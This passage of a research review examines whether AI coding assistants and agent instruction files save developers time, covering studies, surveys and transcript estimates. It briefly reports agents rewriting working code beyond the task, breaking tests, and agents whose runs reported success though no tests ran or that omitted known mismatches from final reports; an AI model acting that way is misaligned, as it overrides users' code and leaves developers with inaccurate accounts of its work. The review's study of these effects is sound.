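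Leverage also does not measure time. It counts every prompt equally, but the prompts left for a person dealt with the hardest errors. In the routing task, GPT-4 wrote a filter that blocked only routes carrying all four of a set of labels, when it should have blocked routes carrying any of them. A checking program gave an example of a route the filter wrongly let through, but GPT-4 could not correct the filter until a person told it to put each condition in a separate block. The person had to work out the fault before writing that one sentence, and leverage does not include that time.

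Mondal and colleagues also assume that a person would otherwise have written every automated prompt, but an engineer might instead have corrected several errors directly in the file. Leverage leaves out preparation, such as writing standing instructions that prevent common mistakes. The researchers had no API access to GPT-4, so they pasted the automated prompts in by hand, and they did not time the work.

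IaCGen, the system Zhang, Pan and colleagues built for their deployment tests, adds help from a person in a similar way. After each failed attempt, the model first receives the name of the stage that failed and later the full error message. With this automatic feedback alone, 55.2% of GPT-4o's templates and 95.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's deployed within 15 attempts.

The researchers then had a cloud engineer write hints for the templates that still failed, such as which address range to add to a network. With hints and up to 25 attempts, every model passed 90% and the Claude models reached 98%. Gains ranged from 2.6 to 37.9 percentage points and were largest for the weakest models.

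Some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts alone. The engineer could also consult the correct template when writing the hints, which a developer with a new task would not have. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the hints took to write. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to find out why a deployment fails, passing the answer to a model may save little time compared with typing the correction.

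### From passing checks to saving time

The time saved by a higher pass rate is proportional to how long failures take to fix. If feedback raises the share of drafts that pass from 46% to 92%, a developer has 46 fewer failures to fix per 100 files. At 15 minutes per repair, that saves an average of 6.9 minutes per file. If the checker points to the faulty line and each repair takes two minutes, the saving is less than one minute per file. The tests above measure pass rates but not repair times.

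An experiment with programmers shows how loosely test scores and time can be connected. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar and colleagues gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of seven models, either as autocomplete or as a chatbot. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The researchers combined the autocomplete and chat versions of each model:

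| Model | Seconds saved per task | Time change |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | −10 (slower) | +3% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 | −16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | −20% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 | −15% |

Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. As a chatbot, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, a standard set of automatically graded programming problems, but people using it were only 8.3% faster than those using CodeLlama-34b, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. People using GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5.

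These models are old, and each group had only about 25 to 40 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. The researchers also added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment. Still, the results give little reason to expect a model that passes twice as many checks to save twice as much time. The effect also varied by task, with people using AI spending 26.3% less time on reorganising data but 11.4% more on algorithm puzzles. None of the tasks involved configuration work.

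Code that passes tests may also need more work before anyone can use it. METR (2026) examined agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and found that maintainers would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests. The agents, from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR does not treat this result as a fixed limit on their ability.

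In an earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), an early-2025 agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It often implemented the main functionality correctly but left problems with test coverage, formatting or general code quality. The researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each one usable.

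That average includes work that failed the tests, so the pull requests that passed probably needed less repair time. On a task that takes two hours by hand, a developer could spend 42 minutes on repairs and still save time if prompting, waiting and reading took less than 78 minutes. On a configuration file that takes half an hour by hand, the repairs alone would take longer than writing it. The researchers estimated the repair times rather than measuring them, and there appear to be no comparable figures for Terraform or Kubernetes files.

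## Experiments on AI-drafted instruction files for coding agents

A drafted agent instruction file is useful only if a coding agent that reads it does a task better, faster or with fewer corrections. Automated checks of the draft cannot measure this, so researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the file.

Developers can draft an instruction file in almost no time with Claude Code's `/init` command or its counterparts in several other agents. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt behind the Codex version asks for the project's structure, build and test commands, coding and naming conventions, and pull request requirements. The experiments measure how the file affects the agent, but mostly leave out the time developers spend reading, correcting and maintaining it.

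### The ETH Zurich study

The fullest test came from ETH Zurich in February 2026. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They used two sets of tasks:

- SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file.
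- The researchers built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. A model wrote the task descriptions and most of the tests. The researchers inspected all of them and loosened the tests for 25 tasks, for example where a test demanded the exact wording of an error message.

Each agent attempted each task once per condition and succeeded if all the tests passed. In one condition, the agent had no instruction file. In another, it had an uncorrected file that its own `/init` command had just drafted. The new tasks also had a third condition, in which the agent had the developers' own file.

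| Tasks and file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | Average success | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% | |
| SWE-bench Lite, AI draft | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% | +20% |
| New tasks, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% | |
| New tasks, AI draft | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% | +23% |
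| New tasks, developers' file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% | +19% |

The success rate with the AI drafts was about 0.5 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points lower on the new tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37).

Agents succeeded 2.4 percentage points more often with the developers' files than with no file, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.21). They succeeded 4.2 points more often with the developers' files than with the AI drafts (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe this gap as 7%, which is its size relative to the drafts' success rate. It is the only significant difference in success among the four they tested, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for four comparisons.

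The evidence that cost rose is much stronger. AI drafts increased the number of steps for every agent on both sets of tasks, and cost increases this large would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001 on both sets).

### Why the drafts cost more without helping

Gloaguen and colleagues examined the agents' actions and found that they followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool that installs Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With an instruction file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 spent 14% to 22% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on reasoning when it had an AI-drafted file.

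Nearly all the instruction files drafted by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen included an overview of the project's layout, but agents took about as many steps to reach the files that needed changing as they did without an overview.

A further experiment suggests why. After generating the drafts, the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects and reran every agent except Claude Code. This time the AI drafts raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. When a project has documentation, an AI draft mostly repeats what the agent can read there anyway. `/init` may therefore be worth running in a project with little documentation.

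Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model remove one kind of content at a time from the drafts and retested GPT-5.2. Removing the testing instructions cut the cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Writing the drafts with a stronger model or a different agent's drafting prompt gave no consistent improvement.

The study measured success by tests, which do not show whether the code follows the project's conventions, and conventions are much of what developers put into these files. A file could also help more in languages that models know less well than Python. The study compared uncorrected AI drafts with files that people wrote or edited. It did not test the most common advice, which is to correct an AI draft, so it cannot show how much an hour of correcting improves one. Some of the developers' files may have started as AI drafts, though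 an AI-text detector rated them as much less likely to be machine-written than the uncorrected drafts.

### A payback sum

The published figures for Sonnet 4.5 on the new tasks show what a file has to pay back:

| | No file | AI draft | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Cost of 500 tasks | $575 | $665 | $650 |
| Success rate | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
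| Cost per solved task | $1.57 | $2.04 | $1.85 |

Over 500 tasks, the AI draft costs an extra $90:

**500 × ($1.33 − $1.15) = $90**

At these success rates, the agent would also solve 40 fewer of the 500 tasks with the draft, and somebody would have to deal with those 40. That figure is too uncertain to include in the calculation. Sonnet attempted only 138 tasks in each condition, so the eight-point gap could be chance, and GPT-5.2 solved slightly more of the same tasks with its own draft than without one.

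The $90 is small next to the cost of a developer's time, which the study did not measure. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its early-2025 trial, it buys 36 minutes. A fuller account would be:

**net saving = instructions the developer no longer repeats − (reading + correcting the draft) − upkeep − extra running cost**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer without an instruction file spends a minute on every fifth task telling the agent something the file would have contained. Over 500 tasks, that takes 100 minutes. She would spend 30 minutes reading and correcting an AI-drafted file and 20 minutes keeping it up to date, so the file would save her 50 minutes overall. At $150 an hour, that time is worth $125, or $35 after subtracting the $90 in extra running costs. If the agent needs reminding on only one task in ten, the file saves no time overall, and using it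 costs her $90.

The ETH experiment could not detect this kind of saving because nobody corrected its agents while they worked. Session records from Baumann and colleagues showed that developers often correct agents, though many of these corrections probably concerned a single task and would not have belonged in an instruction file.

### Shorter runs with AGENTS.md

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) suggests the opposite about efficiency. In the experiment, Codex redid 124 merged pull requests from ten projects, once with the project's own AGENTS.md and once without it. The study included only small changes, with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files.

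| | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −29% |
| Average time | 162.9 seconds | 129.9 seconds | −20% |
| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −17% |
| Median total tokens | 223,707 | 226,582 | +1% |

Output tokens are the text the model writes, and input tokens are the text it reads. Most of the total is input, and the median input was slightly higher when the file was present. Lulla and colleagues did not convert tokens into money, so it is unclear from their results whether the runs became cheaper.

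Some of the apparent conflict with the ETH study comes from what each measured. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced wrong answers. They checked 50 outputs, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. They also kept only projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project, which probably removed the weakest files. The new tasks in the ETH study were somewhat larger, averaging 119 changed lines with a maximum of 1,973.

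The choice of agent does not explain the difference. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that the studies disagree partly because one tested OpenAI's models and the other Anthropic's. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.2, which is closely related to the GPT-5.2-Codex model that Lulla and colleagues used. The developers' files raised its average cost from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, although the margins of error were wide. The type of task and the quality of the files are more likely explanations, but nobody has varied them within one experiment.

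The saving, if real, is in the agent's running time. An average of 33 seconds per task adds up to about 4.6 hours over 500 tasks, but the developer gains those hours only if she would otherwise have spent them waiting for the agent.

### Later experiments

Khatri tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, on up to 17 real tasks from three Python projects with good instruction files. The agent received no file, the whole file, or a set of topic pages that it could open when needed. Across 288 runs, Claude succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts with no file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with topic pages. Codex succeeded in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively.

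None of these differences is significant, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Khatri calculates that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take between 120 and 200 tasks. Khatri also read through the failures, which are more informative. In the near misses, the agent had generally chosen a poor design or made a subtle mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented.

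One project's file included a useful warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, so it needs a follow-up test. It fits the ETH results, because the agent can list the project's folders in a second but could have discovered how slow the tests are only by waiting 20 minutes.

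Developers who correct a draft also have to decide how long the file should be and how to organise it. Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which no agent ever added without the instruction. McMillan then varied four things:

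- the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines
- the position of the instruction in a 250-line file
- the number of instruction files
- whether another file contained an instruction that forbade such comments

None of the four factors (length, position, number of files and contradiction) had a detectable effect. The agent marked 60.0% of functions with the 25-line file and 64.0% with the 500-line one. It marked 63.7% without the contradictory instruction and 64.1% with it. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction have no effect. For position and number of files, the experiment can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

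The task mattered far more. The agent marked 45.1% of functions when it reorganised an existing sidebar and 71.3% when it built a new dashboard page. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session, though this varied by task and McMillan had not set out to test it. The marker is a very simple instruction, so the result may not hold for harder ones, and McMillan did not measure time or task success. But if an agent skips a trivial rule in about a third of functions, the developer still has to check its work, however well she has edited the file. A linter can enforce a rule like this without exceptions.

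### Drafts that nobody revises

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects, found that 26.3% had an instruction file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main folder. Whether developers correct AI drafts of these files is harder to find out, because a finished file rarely shows who wrote the first version.

dos Santos and colleagues used a rough indicator. From 14 articles of practical advice, they compiled a list of six "configuration smells", signs that an instruction file may have a problem, and looked for them in 100 popular projects. One smell is a file that `/init` drafted and nobody touched again. They counted any file with a single commit, and found 24. The projects themselves were still active, and two had made more than 1,500 commits since. A single commit cannot show that a model wrote the file, or that nobody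 corrected the draft before committing it, so 24% is a guess at the number of unrevised drafts.

The share of neglected files varies with the projects studied. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found that 38% of files in a broader sample of open-source projects had never changed, about half the share that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found in company projects.

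The other smells give an idea of what a developer would have to clean up:

- 58 files repeated style rules that a linter or formatter already enforces.
- 42 files had 200 lines or more, and the longest had 1,477.
- 29 files contained instructions for rare tasks, such as adding support for a new operating system, which the agent then loads in every session.
- 16 files contradicted themselves. One told agents to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, in `packages/components`.

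A language model flagged 28 files as contradictory, and a person who read them rejected 12 of those flags, so checking for contradictions still takes some of a developer's time. It is also unclear how much these smells matter, because dos Santos and colleagues did not run agents, and McMillan found no effect of length or of a contradiction between files. Deleting a redundant style rule is quick, but it may not improve the agent's performance.

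Files that developers revise tend to grow. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, followed 448 files through their pull requests. They recorded 4,297 added headings and 1,099 deleted ones, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 categories of content. They found only one recorded change for 40.4% of the files. The median file had a single author, so one person usually does all the upkeep.

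Projects with several instruction files have more to keep consistent. In the census, 2,388 projects had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. Most pointed one file at the other, but 598 maintained separate content in each. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject in different files of the same project, and found that 62 pairs (16.1%) would have led agents to act differently. One location-tracking application told some agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier and others to use Biome. Half of the 386 pairs covered different parts of their project, so some of these differences were probably intentional.

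Shanto and colleagues also came close to measuring how much correction a draft needs. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write instruction files using retrieval, which looks up related text before the model writes. They compared 278 sections with what the developers had written: 19.4% fully preserved the developers' meaning, 61.2% preserved part of it, and 19.4% were missing. A typical partial match gave the general purpose of a section but left out a condition or requirement. Newer models would probably do better, but missing conditions take the most effort to correct because nothing in the draft reminds the developer of them.

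### Statements that are wrong or out of date

Ghimire and Damian compared instruction files with the code they describe. A program extracted 41,090 references to files and folders from 3,346 projects and could not find 5.3% of them. The researchers read a sample and found that many of the missing paths were examples or placeholders, so they estimate that 2.2% of the references were real errors. The figure for README files, which projects write for human readers, was 3.5%.

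Treude and Baltes report a much higher number in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), where a checking program flagged at least one outdated reference in 23.0% of 356 projects. That figure is the share of projects with a flagged reference, not the share of references that were wrong. Ghimire and Damian's results look similar when counted by project, since 28% of their projects had at least one path that the program could not find.

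About 56% of the real errors were paths that were already wrong when they were written. Some belonged to a planned layout that nobody built, and others seem to have been invented. A developer who checks the paths in a draft before committing it would therefore catch more than half of the errors, and a simple script can do most of the checking.

The remaining errors appeared when code moved. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% of the references that had been right went out of date. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, most in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39% were still wrong at the end of the study, typically 59 days later.

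Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts were less reliable. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian could check, the code already violated 33 (18%) when the rules were written. One file told agents not to import a certain library in business code, but the project did so in 107 places. Some of these rules describe how the team wants the code to look after a migration, but few files say so.

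### What agents do with an outdated line

Outdated lines matter because agents tend to obey them. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of a logging library. Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%.

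Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file in most choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority than instructions so that text hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of the agent.

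Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file reversed the result. The added instruction was to follow the existing code wherever it differed from the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, rewrote nothing and passed every test. The sentence takes a minute to add, and the agents' reports show the developer which lines to correct.

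However, Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. When a rule describes a change still in progress, the same sentence would probably undermine the rule. One project in Ghimire and Damian's sample told agents not to import a user-interface library that it was removing, while its code still imported the library in 132 places. An agent that gives priority to existing code might well add another import. A developer can avoid this by stating that the rule is a goal and listing the parts of the code that do not yet follow it.

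Real outdated lines may do less damage than constructed ones. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (November 2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues took three outdated lines from active open-source projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs. They left each line as it was, corrected it or removed it, across 732 runs.

One of the lines gave the command `pytest tests/ifds`, although the tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. Agents ran or opened the old path in 78 of 80 runs. When the outdated line was about where to put new code, they did so in 55 of 80 runs. They never used an outdated reference to a file their tasks did not require.

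The outdated test command found no tests, but this failure was easy to miss. The agents had passed its output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines, and because `tail` ran correctly, the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the repair ran no tests.

The agents usually noticed and recovered, and they fixed nearly every bug whichever version of the line they had. The difference was in the work needed. With the test command, Sonnet made these numbers of tool calls (single actions such as running a command or opening a file) in a typical run:

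| Version of the test command | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Outdated | 7.8 |
| Removed | 7.8 |
| Corrected | 5.8 |

A correct command therefore saved Sonnet about two tool calls compared with a wrong command or none. Haiku's results varied too much to show a difference, and Mehtiyev and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. Two extra calls matter little to a developer in a single run, but the agent repeats them in every session that reaches the line.

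Agents rarely report the problem. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, only 21 mentioned the mismatch in the final report. None of the 732 runs corrected the instruction file, though nobody had asked the agents to do so. A developer who reads only the reports may therefore never learn that a line needs a ten-second correction.

Instruction files sometimes create more work for the developer. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of a single large project, describes at least two cases in which outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, a description of a game's combat system still named old data fields, and the agent used them in the damage calculation. The code looked correct until it failed in testing, and a person had to find the cause. The project now starts each session with a script that warns the agent when code has changed but the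 document describing it has not.

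## Surveys, self-reports and estimates from transcripts

Most experiments on coding agents don't measure how much time developers spend. The easiest way to find out is to ask developers, but people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned the tasks on which developers could use AI, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

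At that rate, a task that takes 60 minutes by hand takes 71 minutes with AI. A developer who thinks AI saved her 20% of her time must believe either that the task took only 48 minutes with AI or that it would have taken 89 minutes by hand.

Experts' forecasts were further off. Becker and colleagues offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted time savings of 39% and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

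The developers knew which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, and their own time records were consistent with the screen recordings. However, they misjudged how their times with AI compared with their times without it.

People sometimes judge correctly whether AI saved them time. In Microsoft's 2024 Security Copilot trial, administrators saved time but tended to overestimate how much.

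### Why people misjudge the saving

A developer who used AI on a task has to imagine how long it would have taken by hand. She also typed less, which may feel like working less, and may forget the time she spent waiting. METR's trial could not separate these explanations, but experiments on much smaller tasks have tested parts of them.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, all take less than five minutes by hand. In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, either by hand or with a chatbot.

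| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted almost correctly how long the tasks would take by hand, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected. For small tasks, this counts against the idea that the error comes from misjudging how long the manual work would take. That explanation could still hold for longer work, because a developer may find it much harder to imagine how long debugging a Terraform file by hand would have taken.

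Most of the unexpected time went on writing the prompt, which took participants 48.7 seconds, and dealing with the answer, which took 37.6 seconds. 41% of the prompts were copies of the task instructions. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Short configuration edits have the same fixed overhead.

Using AI did not correct the error. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or by hand, then let them choose which to use for later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. They were also more inclined to believe that AI was faster.

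There is indirect support for the idea that people mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a related study of 1,237 people, found no overall difference in time between working by hand and working with AI, but people with AI rated the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26). The researchers suggest that the lower effort may have led people to overestimate the time saved, but testing this directly would require changing the effort while keeping the time the same.

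Developers also describe AI's benefits in terms of effort. One engineer told Vella and Blincoe that dull jobs such as updating tests and adding translations were "10x less effort" with AI, which could be true even if the work took just as long. In METR's trial, one participant said that working with AI felt like less effort, and another noticed no difference.

The chatbot in the 1,237-person study answered in less than three seconds, so forgotten waiting cannot explain the error on the small tasks. Reading was a bigger problem. On a logic puzzle, the chatbot gave long answers that were hard to follow, and people spent nearly two minutes longer on the answer than on the prompt. They had expected AI to save them more than two minutes on the puzzle, but it slowed them down by almost as much. A developer given a few hundred lines of Terraform may misjudge the reading time in the same way.

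In METR's trial, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI, which is also too little to explain the gap. However, the wait can lead to a longer absence. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant who described drifting to social media while a prompt ran had just discovered that Cursor could ring a bell when the work was done, and expected this to recover much of the lost time. Waiting probably matters more with today's agents, which can run for many minutes, but no experiment appears to have tested whether people forget the time they spend waiting.

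### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The survey asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful the person's work had become to them, their team or their managers (value).

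The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would be a time change of −67%. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions the person was answering:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to replace you?
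- What fraction of last month's value would you have delivered without AI?

The answers to the first and last questions should be consistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to do what they did in one should have delivered about half the value in one month without it. METR found a clear discrepancy between the two answers, so the wording of the question alone changes the result.

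Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed at that time. They thought AI saved them 20% of their time, a gain of 1.25 times, but they were in fact slower. Most survey respondents had different jobs and may have gained, but their estimate deserves no more trust than the developers' estimate did.

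METR's sample probably favours people with strong views on AI, because only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. The comments from Lightspeed users have a similar problem, since users chose whether to leave them. METR paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200.

METR also examined the seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thinks true gains as high as the survey's averages are possible, but suspects that people would give lower figures if they thought about the question longer.

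METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR offers several possible reasons:

- They know about the gap between belief and measurement in the early-2025 trial, so they correct their estimates downwards.
- They give that trial too much weight and correct too far.
- They do different work, on which AI helps less.
- They have less freedom to switch to work on which AI helps a lot.

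METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, the other groups' answers are too high, because most of them have not made the same correction. Response rates may also explain the difference. METR's staff were much more likely to take part than the strangers it emailed, so the staff sample probably includes more people with modest opinions of AI, who would have ignored an email.

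### Speed, value and work that people would have skipped

People report larger gains in speed than in value partly because AI changes what they choose to do. METR (2026) calls this task substitution and gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she produces four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

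| Day's work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain in speed | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she did before AI (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 | 6 | 1.33 times | −25% |
| What she does now (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times | −33% |

Both figures are correct answers to how much faster AI has made her. The gain in value lies between them, depending on how useful the four extra pull requests are. If value is the square root of (documents × pull requests), it rises from √16 to √32, a factor of about 1.41.

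The range widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 1.67 times on the old work, 2.24 times in value and 3 times on the new work. A survey that asks how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI measures the gain on the new work, which is the highest of the three.

METR calls jobs that people do only because AI has made them cheap "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week having AI build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI helps with nothing else, her speed for the week is still:

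**0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times**

The website may have added very little value to her week. Configuration work includes many similar jobs, such as writing elaborate monitoring rules for a test server, which nobody would have done by hand. An engineer could truthfully report that AI wrote the rules 20 times faster, although she would otherwise have spent no time on them.

METR's ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. People who overestimate the time saved may choose the wrong tasks and gain less on their new work than on their old work.

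### Estimates from recorded work

Researchers can avoid asking people by having a language model estimate how long recorded work would have taken without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, the calculation went as follows:

1. GPT-4o shortened each transcript to a summary but kept the code changes.
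2. GPT-5 decided which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for them without AI. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero.
3. To find the time the person actually spent, a program added up all the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. If they were running several sessions at once, it counted each period only once.
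4. The estimated time without AI, divided by the time spent, gave the gain.

Individual gains ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest gain averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

METR calls these figures a soft upper bound, meaning that the true gain is probably lower. It compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by its staff. They typically differed by a factor of two or three, and GPT-5's were mostly longer. There are several reasons to expect this:

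- GPT-5 tends to count a task as successful if the user simply leaves the session without complaining. It also reads each transcript separately, so it can credit work that the user later undid or had to start again.
- Its estimate is for a typical experienced engineer, but people mostly do work they specialise in and would need less time.
- Some of the work would not have existed without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests, one person would not have done 3.5 of them by hand, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the figure was 27% of the work done with Claude.
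- People use AI where they expect it to help, and spend the rest of the day on other work.

These errors can add up. In an invented example, a developer works with an agent for four hours, and a model estimates that the results would have taken 20 hours by hand.

| Correction | Hours without AI | Hours worked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 20 | 4 | 5 times |
| Leave out 2 hours of work that she later undid | 18 | 4 | 4.5 times |
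| Allow for her experience, which cuts the time by a third | 12 | 4 | 3 times |
| Leave out a 4-hour dashboard she would never have built by hand | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| Add 4 hours of meetings and other work without AI | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |

If the dashboard is of some use, the gain on the work with the agent is between twofold and threefold. Even a twofold gain is substantial, so the corrections do not suggest that AI saved her nothing.

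METR also asked several staff members to estimate their own gains for a few days. All their estimates were lower than those from the transcripts. Self-reports therefore don't always give the highest estimates, though these came from the group that gave the lowest answers in METR's survey.

The method has extra problems with configuration files. A one-minute request to change a port number counts as ten minutes of work, which makes AI look slower than it was. If the developer then spends half an hour reading a Terraform draft without typing to the agent, most of that time does not count, which makes AI look faster than it was. Prompting for an instruction file adds to the time worked but not to the estimated value, because METR told GPT-5 to value writing a CLAUDE.md file at zero minutes, reasoning that nobody would need one without an agent.

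Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and the researchers used the middle estimate. They added up the estimated hours per day for 41 core contributors. Between April and mid-June 2026, 8.2% of the days on which these people contributed contained at least 24 hours of estimated work. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, though that was only two days out of 101, and 0.7% in the quarter after that.

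People need sleep, so days with 24 hours' worth of manual work suggest that AI helped a great deal. But Epoch AI could not calculate a gain because it did not know how many hours anyone had worked. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The same models made the estimates for every quarter, so the upward trend is more reliable than the level.

Counting only merged work gives failed sessions no credit, which avoids one of the problems in METR's method. The other problems remain, and Epoch AI says its results give only an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The researchers also divided each pull request's hours among the days with commits, so if an engineer worked for three days and committed once, all the hours would fall on one day.

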